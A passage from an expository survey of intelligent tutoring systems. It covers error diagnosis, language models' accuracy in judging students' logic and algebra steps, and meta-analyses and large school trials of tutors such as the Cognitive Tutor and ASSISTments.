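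A student who answers 36 to 62 − 38 and one who answers 34 both break this constraint. The tutor shows them the same message, although the first swapped the ones digits and the second borrowed without reducing the 6. A bug catalog would distinguish the two errors, but the constraint also catches faulty procedures that nobody has cataloged.

A constraint has to allow every valid method. Some schools used to teach "equal additions", in which the student adds ten to the top 2 and one to the bottom 3, then works out 12 − 8 = 4 and 6 − 4 = 2. The answer, 24, is correct, but the method breaks the constraint above.

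*A Computational Toolkit for Engagement and Scalable Assessment* (2026) describes Logicat, a checker for a large logic course that also works without a list of misconceptions. It tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by the rule the student cites. Students can find an unsupported line as they work, and they still have to plan the proof themselves.

### Explaining the error or reteaching the method

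In 1989, Derek Sleeman and colleagues reported studies of whether diagnosing errors helps students. As Nicolson describes the design, human tutors taught high-school students to solve linear equations. In one condition, called model-based remediation, the tutor identified the type of error a student had made and explained why it was wrong. In another, the tutor ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure again. A control group received no extra help.

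Reteaching and model-based remediation both worked better than no help, and they worked equally well. Sleeman and colleagues concluded that when teaching is mainly about rules and procedures, "remedial reteaching appears to be as effective as model-based remediation". They inferred that classical computer-assisted instruction would be as effective as an ITS. The studies do not fully support that inference, because an ITS also locates errors at individual steps and chooses problems, and the studies did not vary either of those.

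Nicolson challenged the conclusion with SUMIT, an arithmetic program whose diagnosis the experimenter could switch off. A class of nine-year-olds took a subtraction test on paper, and Nicolson split them into two matched groups. Each child then had two 30-minute sessions with the program and took another paper test.

| | With diagnosis | Without diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Message after an error | a short reminder about the likely cause | "Bad luck, please try again" |
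| Explanation of the correct method | on request or after three errors | on request or after three errors |
| Average gain in score | 0.75 SD | 0.30 SD |

The difference in score gains was not statistically significant, but the group with diagnosis got rid of significantly more bugs, mostly because of a few children who started out weak. One of them went from 5 right answers out of 30 to all 30.

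Nicolson suggests several reasons the results differed from Sleeman's. SUMIT's messages were brief, whereas the algebra tutors gave long explanations that took time away from reteaching. The arithmetic diagnoses also came from a large collection of real errors. Diagnosis seemed to help mainly the weaker children, while those who understood a procedure better may only need to know they have made a mistake.

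Another problem with Nicolson's comparison is that the advantage may have come from earlier help, with the diagnosis contributing little. A reminder such as "add in the 1 you've carried" gives the child the correct next move as well as the cause of the error. Children in the other group usually had to make three errors before the program offered that kind of information.

### When a diagnosis is worth having

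In *Bypassing the Intractable Problem of Student Modelling* (1988), AI-in-education researcher John Self argued that tutors should not diagnose what they cannot treat. It may be impossible to model everything a student believes, but a tutor needs only the details that would change what it does next. Self also recommended asking students what they were thinking instead of guessing.

An invented example shows what the argument implies. Half of a class takes the smaller digit from the larger, and the other half forgets to reduce the next digit after borrowing. A lesson on a student's own bug adds 20 points to a later test, a lesson on the other bug adds 5, and plain reteaching adds 15. If the tutor diagnoses correctly with probability *r*, then:

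**Average gain from targeted lessons** = 20*r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 + 15*r*

This is better than reteaching only if *r* is above two thirds. If the diagnostic questions take up time worth 2 points, *r* has to be above 0.8. Unstable bugs make a high *r* harder to reach, because a correct diagnosis can be wrong by the next lesson. And if a lesson on the student's own bug adds no more than reteaching does, as Sleeman's result suggests, even perfect diagnosis has no advantage over reteaching.

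The skeptical reading of Sleeman and Self is that a tutor can usually skip the diagnosis and reteach. An experiment would count against this reading if targeted explanations beat reteaching on a later unaided test when both started at the same moment and took equally long. The evidence would be stronger if some students received explanations meant for a different bug and learned less from them, because if they learned just as much, the benefit could not come from the diagnosis.

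There is also a theoretical reason to expect targeted help to work, contrary to the skeptical reading. LearnLab, a research center on learning, draws on the psychologist Robert Siegler's view that improvement requires both weakening the wrong rule and strengthening the right one. Some algebra students believe they can remove any term by subtracting it, and overlook a minus sign in front of it. Given x − 3 = 7, such a student might subtract 3 from the right-hand side and get 4 instead of 10. Reteaching could strengthen the correct rule but leave the wrong one in place, so the student might make the same mistake on the next test. This theory doesn't establish that targeted help works, and a later review by Ma and colleagues found gains from tutoring systems with or without misconception modeling.

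### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model can comment on a student's reasoning without a catalog of bugs or a set of constraints, but its comments are useful only if it can tell good reasoning from bad. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested several ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, on college algebra. The models gave the right final answer to 85.5% of the problems. But when people posing as students asked the models for help, only 56.6% of the conversations were free of errors.

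*Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest* (Yasir, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined single steps in propositional logic, which deals with statements built from words such as "and", "not" and "if". The researchers took 516 unfinished proofs from the records of a university tutoring system and mapped every step that the system's 15 rules of inference allow, so they could classify any next step as optimal, valid but no closer to the conclusion, or incorrect. A step also counted as incorrect if it cited the wrong rule or the wrong earlier lines.

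Seven language models each played the student, proposing a next step for every proof, and then judged their own steps as tutors. The judging model always had the correct next step in front of it, and in two of the three test conditions it also had the rule and earlier lines that justified it. All seven recognized optimal steps almost perfectly. That is a modest achievement, since they could compare the step with the answer they had been given. They did much worse on the other steps:

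| Model | Valid but indirect steps rejected | Incorrect steps accepted | Difference in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% | 33 points |
| o3 | 41% | 30% | 30 points |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 54% | 19 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% | 17 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 55% | 28% | 17 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% | 14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B (fewer than 50 steps) | 91% | 6% | 2 points |

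The last column is the share of valid indirect steps a model accepted minus the share of incorrect steps it accepted. A model that guessed would score 0, and a perfect model would score 100. Llama caught the most incorrect steps, but only because it rejected nearly everything that differed from the answer key. Gemini instead approved most steps, right or wrong.

In one case, a simulated student claimed that "if B, then not N" is the contrapositive of "if not B, then not N". The real contrapositive is "if N, then B". Although the tutor had the full solution, it congratulated the student on recognizing the contrapositive. That reply would give a real student a new reason to keep the mistake.

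Yasir and colleagues found that giving the models more of the solution made almost no difference, which supports their claim that missing information was not the main problem. They suggest that the limits are architectural, but more than 95% of the variation in performance came from the choice of model, so a better model might do much better. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025. Each also judged steps it had just proposed, so it may have been more likely to approve its own errors. Steps written by real students could produce different rates.

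Differences between models were even larger in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026). The researchers checked 1,000 tutor replies per model for factual errors, including invented details about the student's solution. GPT-5's replies were factually correct 97% of the time when the student was wrong and 95% when the student was right. For the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the figures were 16% and 59%.

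GPT-5 also judged the replies, so it may have favored its own, and the students were simulated. A reply can also be factually correct without diagnosing anything. Half of the replies from SocraticLM, an older tutoring model, were factually correct, partly because it often asked generic questions that avoided the student's specific mistake.

### Adding a formal checker

Yasir and colleagues recommend leaving the diagnosis to a system that can identify every valid step and using a language model for the conversation. *LeanTutor* (2026) describes a similar tutor for mathematical proofs. The tutor translates the student's proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A language model then receives the checker's error message, a correct next step and a list of six errors that students often make in this type of proof. The model uses this information to point out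 the error, give a hint and, if necessary, state the next step.

The translation can also hide a student's mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that a similar system sometimes corrected small mistakes while translating, so the checker approved a statement the student had not written. For example, a student might leave out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the translation would put it back. The system then translated the verified statement back into ordinary language, and in 11 cases students found their mistake by noticing that this version differed from theirs, which a check mark alone would not have shown them.

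Even an accurate message can leave a student's misunderstanding uncorrected. One student in the same study was sure that every matrix has a norm, a measure of its size, and rejected the system's message that the expression was undefined. The student searched the web, found an AI-generated answer that began "Yes, you can", and stopped reading. The student went back to the search result only after a later message pointed out that a matrix cannot equal a single number, and then read that the answer referred to particular kinds of norm. The system had located the error correctly the first time, but its message didn't mention the different kinds of norm, which the student had misunderstood.

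## How much did tutoring systems raise test scores?

Bloom (1984), in *The 2 Sigma Problem*, reported that one-to-one human tutoring put the average student 2 standard deviations (SD) above the average student in a conventional class. Developers have compared their computer tutors with that figure for forty years. Later reviews of human and computer tutoring have found much smaller average gains. Their averages differ mainly because they include different studies, tests and comparison groups.

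### Bloom's two sigmas

Bloom relied on the dissertations of two doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to three kinds of teaching for three weeks:

- Conventional classes had about 30 students per teacher and took tests for marks.
- Mastery learning classes had the same kind of lessons, but also took short tests to find out what each student had missed, followed by corrections and retesting.
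- Tutored students learned from a tutor instead of attending class, and also had quizzes, corrections and retests.

The tutored students finished about 2 SD ahead of the conventional classes, but by Kulik and Fletcher's account, mastery learning without a tutor gave 1.2 SD, which leaves 0.8 SD for the tutors. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, used the average effects from the two dissertations and got 1.06 SD for mastery learning and 0.85 SD for tutoring. Both calculations assume that the two effects add up. Neither Anania nor Burke tested tutoring without mastery learning, so nobody can check that assumption from their data.

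The simplest explanation for the rest is that the experiments favored large effects. In *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, von Hippel (2024) went back to the dissertations and found that the students were learning probability or mapmaking, which Anania and Burke chose because the topics were unfamiliar. Large gains are easier when students start from nothing and the test covers only the three weeks of instruction. Tutored students also got about an hour more instruction per week than the conventional classes. Bloom wrote that "the need for corrective work under tutoring is very small", but in the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored students scored 30 percentage points higher on the retest than on the first quiz.

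### Later estimates for human tutors

In a 2020 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) of 96 randomized studies of tutoring, Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations (SD). Von Hippel notes that none of the 96 reached 2 SD. In a 1982 review of 65 studies, Cohen, Kulik and Kulik found one that did, an experiment that tutored 32 students. Kulik and Fletcher list five meta-analyses of human tutoring, with average effects between 0.30 and 0.79 SD and a median of 0.40.

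Training tutors seems to make only a small difference. Olney and colleagues cite average gains of 0.41 SD for trained tutors and 0.36 SD for untrained ones.

Large programs can do much worse. Between 2008 and 2012, four big US school districts paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per eligible student for tutoring. Students averaged half an hour a week with a tutor, who usually taught several children at once. Carolyn Heinrich and colleagues found a gain only in Chicago, where it was 0.06 SD.

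### Where finer interaction stops paying

People who build computer tutors long assumed that more frequent interaction meant more learning. By that reasoning, answer-based programs should help least, then step-based programs, then substep-based programs, and human tutors should help most. A substep-based program discusses the reasoning behind a step. For example, after a physics student enters an equation, it might prompt the student to explain why that equation applies.

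VanLehn tested the assumption in a 2011 review. VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, lists all ten comparisons between the types:

| Comparison | Number of results | Average effect (SD) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based vs. no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 | 40% |
| Step-based vs. no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 | 68% |
| Substep-based vs. no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 | 54% |
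| Human vs. no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 | 80% |
| Step-based vs. answer-based | 2 | 0.40 | 50% |
| Substep-based vs. answer-based | 6 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Human vs. answer-based | 1 | −0.04 | 0% |
| Substep-based vs. step-based | 11 | 0.16 | 0% |
| Human vs. step-based | 10 | 0.21 | 30% |
| Human vs. substep-based | 5 | −0.12 | 0% |

VanLehn concluded that learning rises from no tutoring to answer-based tutoring, rises again with step-based tutoring, and then levels off, a pattern called the interaction plateau hypothesis. According to VanLehn's explanation, as summarized in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes* (Ma, Adesope and colleagues, 2014), hints about a final answer offer so little support that programs usually let students quit after several failed attempts, while help with each step can get them to the end of the problem. If that is right, a conversation about each step has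 less to add.

Only two of the 264 results compare step-based with answer-based tutoring directly, and only one of those was significant. Comparing types of tutoring by their average gains over no tutoring is risky because the control groups differed. By those averages, substep-based tutoring appears 0.36 SD worse than step-based tutoring, but it was 0.16 SD better in the 11 direct comparisons.

Kulik and Fletcher trace this contradiction to the control groups. In several substep studies, control students read text taken from the tutor's own explanations, which is much harder to beat than an ordinary lesson. In studies where the control group had conventional classes, step-based tutors averaged 0.60 SD and substep-based tutors averaged 0.63. That supports a plateau between those two types. The case for placing human tutors on the same plateau is weaker, since they were 0.21 SD ahead of step-based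 programs, a difference some reviewers would consider worthwhile.

### What each review counted

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013) found that tutoring systems had almost no effect in school mathematics. A year later, Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found a moderate effect in colleges. Ma and colleagues also found a moderate effect, and Kulik and Fletcher found a larger one.

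| Review | Studies included | Comparison groups | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, 2013 | School mathematics, 1990 to mid-2011, at least eight students per group | Mostly regular classes | 0.01 to 0.09 |
| Their college review, 2014 | College subjects, 1990 to 2011 | Classes, human tutors, self-study or no teaching | about 0.35 |
| Ma and colleagues, 2014 | All subjects and levels, before 2013 | Any other teaching | 0.41 |
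| Kulik and Fletcher, 2016 | All subjects and levels, at least 30 minutes of tutoring | Conventional teaching only | 0.66 (median) |

The reviewers also disagreed about what an ITS is. Ma and colleagues required a program to model several aspects of the student's knowledge or state of mind and to adapt its teaching to that model, and they accepted answer-based programs that did so. Kulik and Fletcher required a program to give help during the problem, which excluded answer-based programs. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's broader definition, "self-paced, learner-led, highly adaptive, and interactive learning environments", included products such as Plato Algebra and Larson Algebra, which Kulik and Fletcher regard as ordinary computer-assisted instruction.

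Kulik and Fletcher were strict in other ways too, and kept only 50 of about 550 candidate reports. They excluded school grades, tests that reused questions from the lessons, and studies whose groups began 0.5 SD or more apart. They also excluded trials seriously disrupted by software faults or poor administration. That makes sense for measuring what a working tutor can do, but a school's results would include any such failures, so it should probably expect less than 0.66 SD.

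The average effect also depends on how studies are weighted. The largest study in Kulik and Fletcher's review had 9,840 students and the smallest had 24, but the main analysis counted them equally. Strict weighting by precision would have given the largest study nearly 750 times the influence of the smallest. A milder scheme, with a ratio of about five to one, lowered the average from 0.62 to 0.50 SD.

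Two of the 50 studies approached or passed Bloom's figure. Both tested the Digital Tutor, a system for training US Navy information technology staff. In one, students scored 1.97 SD higher after 8 weeks than a classroom group did after 17. In the other, they scored 3.18 SD higher after 16 weeks than a classroom group did after 35. The trials had 40 and 24 participants, counting both groups. They show that a computer tutor can produce a very large gain in one intensive course, but no other study in the collection found a gain nearly as large.

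### Local and standardized tests

The kind of test explained more of the variation in effect sizes in Kulik and Fletcher's review than any other feature they examined. The average effect was 0.73 SD in studies that used tests written by researchers or teachers for that course, 0.13 SD in studies that used standardized tests, and 0.45 SD in the three studies that used both.

Most of the standardized tests came from large evaluations of the Cognitive Tutor in school algebra, so this gap could reflect the subject, the students' ages or the size of the trials. But a few studies gave both kinds of test to the same students:

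| Study | Local test (SD) | Standardized test or questions (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra, 1997 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Grade 7 mathematics, 2001 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Grade 8 mathematics, 2002 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

The subject, students and tutor are the same in both columns, so the difference must come from the test. Human tutoring followed the same pattern in the 1982 review, with an average effect of 0.84 SD on researcher-developed tests and 0.27 SD on standardized ones.

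The same improvement can produce a large effect on a local test and a small one on a standardized test. Suppose a tutor raises students' scores on its own topics by 15 percentage points. A local test has 20 questions, all on those topics, so students gain 3 questions. If the standard deviation (SD) is 4 questions, the effect is 0.75 SD. A standardized test has 50 questions, but only 10 cover those topics, so students gain 1.5 questions. If the SD is 10 questions, the effect is 0.15 SD.

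The students have learned the same amount in both cases. A small effect on a standardized test therefore doesn't prove that a tutor taught nothing, though it may disappoint a district that bought the tutor to raise state test scores. The type of question can widen the gap further. The Cognitive Tutor taught problem solving, while the standardized tests were multiple-choice and, in Kulik and Fletcher's view, mostly required students to recognize right answers. They recommend using both kinds of test.

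The type of test also explains part of the disagreement about school mathematics. On standardized tests alone, Kulik and Fletcher found an effect of 0.10 SD and Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found 0.02, which are close. On local measures, they found 0.72 and 0.19 SD. Differences in how broadly the two reviews defined an ITS and whether they included course grades may explain some of that gap.

The exception is Ma and colleagues, who found nearly the same average effect on standardized tests (0.42 SD) as on tests that researchers had developed (0.41 SD). When they gave large studies much more weight, the averages became 0.27 and 0.40, so among studies with standardized tests, the larger ones must have found smaller effects.

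### What the other students were doing

A tutor's effect size also depends on what the control group gets. Ma and colleagues calculated separate averages:

| Control group | Number of results | Advantage of the ITS (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 9 | 1.23 |
| Other computer-based instruction | 15 | 0.57 |
| Teaching in large groups | 66 | 0.44 |
| Textbook or workbook alone | 17 | 0.36 |
| Teaching in small groups | 4 | 0.05 |
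| Human tutor | 5 | −0.11 |

The figure in the first row is nearly three times the figure in the third, so anyone selling a tutor has an incentive to test it against a control group that gets no teaching.

The hardest comparison gives control students the tutor's material without the tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher found six reports that did this. Some control students read text derived from the tutor's dialogues, and others watched recordings of someone else's session. The tutor's average advantage was only 0.18 SD. This suggests that much of what students gain from a tutoring system may come from good explanations and well-chosen content, which a book or video could also provide. All six reports tested substep-based tutors, mostly in short sessions, so the figure may not hold for a year of step-by-step algebra practice. Ma and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results,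 because developers plan an ITS in unusual detail and that planning might have improved any method of teaching.

Researchers disagree about whether computer tutors outperform human ones. Kulik and Fletcher compared their median effect of 0.66 SD with the 0.40 SD typical of human tutoring and concluded that computer tutors had overtaken human ones. Olney and colleagues objected that the two bodies of research used different mixes of tests. Human tutors had larger effects both on tests that researchers developed (0.84 SD versus 0.73) and on standardized tests (0.27 versus 0.13). Direct comparisons, which avoid this problem, slightly favor human tutors, by 0.11 SD in Ma and colleagues' review (five studies) and by 0.25 SD in the 2014 college review (three studies), but neither difference was statistically significant.

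Olney and colleagues also ran a direct comparison of their own, with 34 tenth graders in a biology course. The students alternated between Guru, a computer tutor that imitates expert human tutors, and people who knew biology well but weren't expert tutors. Both kinds of session lasted about 35 minutes and came on top of regular lessons. Compared with topics that students had met only in class, the gains were:

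| | Test right after the session | Test one to two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Guru | 0.71 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Human tutor | 0.66 SD | 0.39 SD |

The two did about equally well, and about half of the advantage disappeared within two weeks. Some of the rest may reflect the extra time, since the comparison topics got no additional session.

### Study length, design and missing results

Three of the reviews compared effect sizes by study length, by whether the study was randomized, and by whether it was published. All figures are in standard deviations (SD).

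| | Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper | Ma and colleagues | Kulik and Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter studies | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| Longer studies | −0.01 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Random assignment | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Other assignment | 0.12 | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Published, or in a journal | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Unpublished, or outside journals | −0.01 | 0.27 to 0.46 | 0.46 |

"Longer" means at least a school year in the first column, more than a month in the second and at least eight weeks in the third. Only Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper found a much smaller effect in longer studies. This may be because novelty wears off, or because year-long school studies tend to end with a standardized test. Kulik and Fletcher's data support the second explanation, because once they held test type constant, no other feature of a study was related to its result.

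The rows on assignment are more troubling because all three reviews report smaller effects when students were assigned at random, although few of these differences are statistically reliable. In Ma and colleagues' review, the highest figure, 0.54, comes from studies that neither assigned students at random nor adjusted for prior knowledge, so some of the tutored students may have been ahead from the start.

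Publication bias arises when disappointing results stay unpublished. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper checked for it with trim and fill, a method that finds high results with no matching low ones and adds the low results that seem to be missing. This cut their highest average from 0.09 to 0.03 SD. Ma and colleagues instead calculated that it would take 656 missing studies with no effect to bring their average down to 0.05 SD. It is unlikely that so many studies went unpublished, so publication bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though a smaller number of missing studies could have inflated it.

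In every review, students with a computer tutor do on average at least about as well as students in ordinary classes, but their advantage is far less than 2 SD. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the test and the comparison group, so a claim that a new tutor "raises scores by 0.7 SD" means little unless its developers name both.

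## Why did large school trials often find no gain?

The largest trials tested whether students who used a tutor finished the year ahead of students in ordinary classes, and several found no gain. Results for the Cognitive Tutor were disappointing in some of these trials, although early versions had raised scores by about 1 SD in studies that Kulik and Fletcher cite. Possible reasons include too little use, teachers who departed from the design, inexperience, strong control classes and unsuitable tests. The trials recorded enough detail to check most of these.

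### The federal software study

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 called for a national study of educational technology. The US Department of Education picked 16 reading and math products from 160 submissions, partly on evidence that they worked. For *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products*, Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues (2007) recruited 439 volunteer teachers in 132 schools, which had more poverty than average. Within each school, they randomly chose which teachers would use a product. Vendors trained the teachers, who then decided how much to use the software, as they would after an ordinary purchase. Students took standardized tests in fall and spring.

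| | Students | Logged use per student | Spring score with software | Spring score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 1 | 2,619 | almost 30 hours | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| Reading, grade 4 | 2,265 | 7 or 20 hours, depending on the product | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Math, grade 6 | 3,136 | 17 hours | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| Algebra | 1,404 | 15 hours | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 99 with a national average of 50, and the last gives the percentage of correct answers. None of the differences was statistically significant. The effect was 0.07 SD in grade 6 math and −0.06 SD in algebra.

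The p-values for these two null results imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly −0.03 to 0.17 SD for grade 6 and −0.18 to 0.06 SD for algebra. The study could easily have missed a worthwhile gain in grade 6, but a gain of 0.2 SD in algebra is unlikely.

The algebra result combines the Cognitive Tutor with two products that Kulik and Fletcher don't count as ITSs. A follow-up, *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009), added a second year of students and reported on ten products separately. Classes with the Cognitive Tutor scored 1.3 percentage points lower than the other classes, with a confidence interval from 3.6 points lower to 1.1 points higher. Only LeapTrack, a reading program for fourth graders, had a significant positive effect.

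The second year of the study had about a third as many students as the first and no classroom observations. Christopher Dede, a professor of learning technologies at Harvard, told Education Week (2009) that the second year's methods were weaker than the first's and that the study gave school leaders no strong basis for decisions.

### RAND's trials of the Cognitive Tutor

John Pane and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, published a trial of Cognitive Tutor Geometry in 2010. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), they randomly assigned students in eight Baltimore County high schools to the Cognitive Tutor course or the standard one. Each teacher taught one class of each, so better teachers couldn't explain the result. The analysis covered 669 students over three school years. On the district's geometry test, the Cognitive Tutor students scored significantly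 lower, by 8 percentile points (about 0.2 SD). Many students left the study early, but the remaining groups had started at a similar level.

RAND's algebra trial, which Pane and colleagues published in 2014, was much larger, with about 25,500 students in 73 high schools and 74 middle schools across seven states. The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned them to adopt Cognitive Tutor Algebra I or keep their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. The researchers measured results with a 32-question multiple-choice algebra exam.

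The researchers found no significant effect in the first year. In the second year, high-school students in the Cognitive Tutor schools scored about 0.2 SD higher, which would move an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. The middle schools had no significant gain in either year. When the What Works Clearinghouse corrected for multiple comparisons, the high schools' second-year gain was no longer significant. It put their advantage over both years together at 3 percentile points.

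The trial also tested a full course, not just software. Cognitive Tutor Algebra I combines three days a week of textbook work and class discussion with two days at the computer. Teachers in the Cognitive Tutor schools reported more group work, and K-12 Dive notes that RAND couldn't determine whether the software or the whole program had caused the gain.

### Changing verdicts on the same tutor

In 2009, the Clearinghouse examined 27 high-school evaluations of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I and accepted six. Kulik and Fletcher report that the average effect in those six was close to zero, a drop from the 50th to the 49th percentile. A year later, the What Works Clearinghouse's *Carnegie Learning Curricula and Cognitive Tutor Software* (2010) accepted four studies, with an average of −4 percentile points. The 2016 review put the average at +4 and rated the effects on algebra "mixed". It drew on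 five studies:

| Study of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I | Students | Change in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| Maui, 2005–06 | 344 | −7 |
| Oklahoma, 2000–01 | 255 | +15 |
| Federal study, second year | 270 | −9 |
| RAND high schools | 11,066 | +3 |
| Pittsburgh, 1993–94 | 247 | +19 |

The average rose from −4 to +4 because it now includes the Oklahoma and Pittsburgh studies, which the 2010 review had excluded, so the rise doesn't show that the tutor improved. Those two studies are the oldest and most favorable, and the other three average −4. The Pittsburgh study also compared classes matched on earlier grades, without random assignment. Counting every student equally gives +3, but that mostly reflects RAND's result, since RAND supplied 91% of the students. The best single estimate is therefore RAND's, a gain of less than 0.1 SD over two years.

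### Two homework trials that found gains

ASSISTments, a math tutor, did better in a large trial. *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement* (Roschelle et al., 2016) reports on 2,850 seventh graders in 43 schools in Maine, where the state gave every seventh grader a laptop. In schools randomly assigned to use ASSISTments, students got feedback and hints as they did their homework, and teachers got a report on which problems students had trouble with. The other schools kept their usual homework. At the end of the year, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized test, and students with low earlier scores gained the most.

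Mingyu Feng and colleagues repeated the trial in 63 North Carolina schools. The pandemic closed schools before the planned test in spring 2020, so they used the state test that students took a year later, in eighth grade. Students from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher. The effect is small, but few trials of tutoring software have measured how students perform unaided so long after the help ended.

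### Hours of use

Students in the federal study used the software much less than their teachers planned. Algebra teachers reported scheduling 46 hours a year, but the software logged only 15, about a tenth of a year's math lessons. In grade 6 the figures were 51 and 17.

If low use caused the null results, classes that used the software more should have gained more. Dynarski and colleagues found this pattern in fourth-grade reading but not in first-grade reading or sixth-grade math. In algebra, more use went with smaller gains, but the relationship was not significant. These comparisons are weak evidence because nobody assigned classes to different amounts of use.

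RAND's trial is harder to explain this way. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) analyzed software logs from 18 of the high schools that used the Cognitive Tutor. The median student spent 33 hours on the software in the first year, when there was no effect, and 24 hours in the second, when there was one. The median number of problems also fell, from 309 to 228.

Comparisons between trials don't support it either. In the second year of the federal study, Cognitive Tutor students averaged about 31 hours and still scored below their control group. The Maine students used ASSISTments for less than ten minutes a night, three or four nights a week, which adds up to at most about 20 hours a year.

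More use may still help particular students. Israni and colleagues cite an analysis of the RAND data in which students who attempted more sections had larger gains. The analysis used principal stratification, which compares these students with control students who would probably have attempted as many sections if they'd had the software. This is fairer than comparing heavy users with light ones, but it depends on correctly predicting which control students would have done so.

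### Experience, control classes and tests

RAND's second-year gain suggests that schools need a year to learn how to use a tutor. Campuzano and colleagues tested this with the 115 teachers who stayed in the federal study for both years. The effect of algebra software rose significantly in the second year. In grade 6 math, the effect was negative in both years and became significantly worse, while the reading effects did not change significantly. So schools may need a learning period for algebra software, but experience doesn't improve results in every subject. The 115 teachers were only 27% of those who started, so they may not have been typical.

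The federal study gives little support to the explanation that control classes were too strong. Control teachers used other math software for only about three hours a year, and their algebra students showed little learning on the exam. Guessing alone gives 25% on that test, and both groups got about 31% right in the fall. In the spring, the software group got 35% and the control group 38%, a gain of one or two questions out of 25.

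Such a hard test makes any effect look smaller. If a student had a 38% chance of answering each of 25 questions correctly, luck alone would make their score vary by nearly 10 percentage points from one sitting to the next, and the whole control group's scores had an SD of only about 14 points. An easier test might have shown a clearer difference, but it would probably not have turned the algebra result into a gain, because noise shrinks an effect without changing its direction.

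What the software replaced may matter more than how strong the control classes were. In the algebra classrooms, observers saw students practicing individually 88% of the time when they used the software, compared with 34% in control classes, which spent more time on lectures and questions. The software therefore had to be better than a teacher's lesson to produce any gain. ASSISTments replaced homework on which students usually get no feedback until the next day, which is probably easier to improve on. This could explain why it achieved more in a similar number of hours, but no trial has directly compared replacing lessons with replacing homework.

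A mismatch between tutor and test may have hidden a gain in Baltimore County, where the district's own test probably suited its standard course. A mismatch can't explain the change between RAND's two years, because students took the same exam in both years. The gain in Maine also appeared on a standardized test.

### Average effects and effects on users

School trials usually measure the effect of giving students access to a tutor, whether or not they use it. If students who don't use it gain nothing, then

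**Average effect** = share of students who use the tutor × effect on those students

*The 5 Percent Problem* (Laurence Holt, 2024) points out how small the share of students who use a program as recommended can be. A study by Khan Academy reported a gain of 0.26 SD for students who used its math program as recommended, but only about 5% of students did. If nobody else benefited, the average effect was 0.05 × 0.26 = 0.013 SD, far too small for any of the trials above to detect.

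The 0.26 SD gain among heavy users is doubtful, because students who practice every week may be more motivated than their classmates or have more attentive teachers. If they would have finished 0.2 SD ahead without the program, the software added only 0.06 SD. Researchers can match heavy and light users on earlier scores, but those scores don't fully capture motivation.

Random assignment allows a better estimate. Researchers can compare everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who was not, then scale up the difference to allow for those who hardly used it. In a trial of Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* (2026) reports a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD from assignment and an implied gain of up to 0.14 SD from a full year of active use. A district buying licenses for everyone needs the first figure, while a developer who wants to know whether the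 teaching works needs the second. Raising the second figure won't help most students if they rarely open the program.

### Mastery as an objective

The Cognitive Tutor's objective is mastery of every skill in a section, but schools in RAND's trial often overrode it. Israni and colleagues found that students frequently left sections they hadn't mastered. Teachers moved some of them ahead to catch up with the class, skip easy material, or cover topics before a state exam. Many schools also had the units reordered to fit local requirements. All this was more common in the second year, when the effect was larger.

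Despite that pattern, ignoring the mastery rule may have done harm. When the researchers compared students within the trial, moving a student on early appeared to lower the final test score, although the effect varied widely between classrooms. They also cite an analysis in which students who were more likely to master their sections may have gained less from the tutor, which casts doubt on mastery as the source of the gain. Nobody randomly assigned students to master a section or leave it early, so these findings can't show whether the objective was good.

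A null result can't show whether a tutor's objective is sound. A trial can find no gain because the tutor optimizes the wrong thing, because students rarely use it, or because teachers override it. The result shows that the course, as schools ran it, did not measurably beat the alternative on that test. Testing the objective itself requires an experiment like Atkinson's with German vocabulary, which varied only how the next word was chosen.

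## How can students answer correctly without learning?

In the large school trials, more hours on a tutor were not reliably associated with larger gains. One possible reason is that some students get the program to give them the answers. A Cognitive Tutor doesn't let students move past a step until they enter a right answer, so these students finish a problem with the same correct work as students who worked it out themselves.

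### Gaming the system

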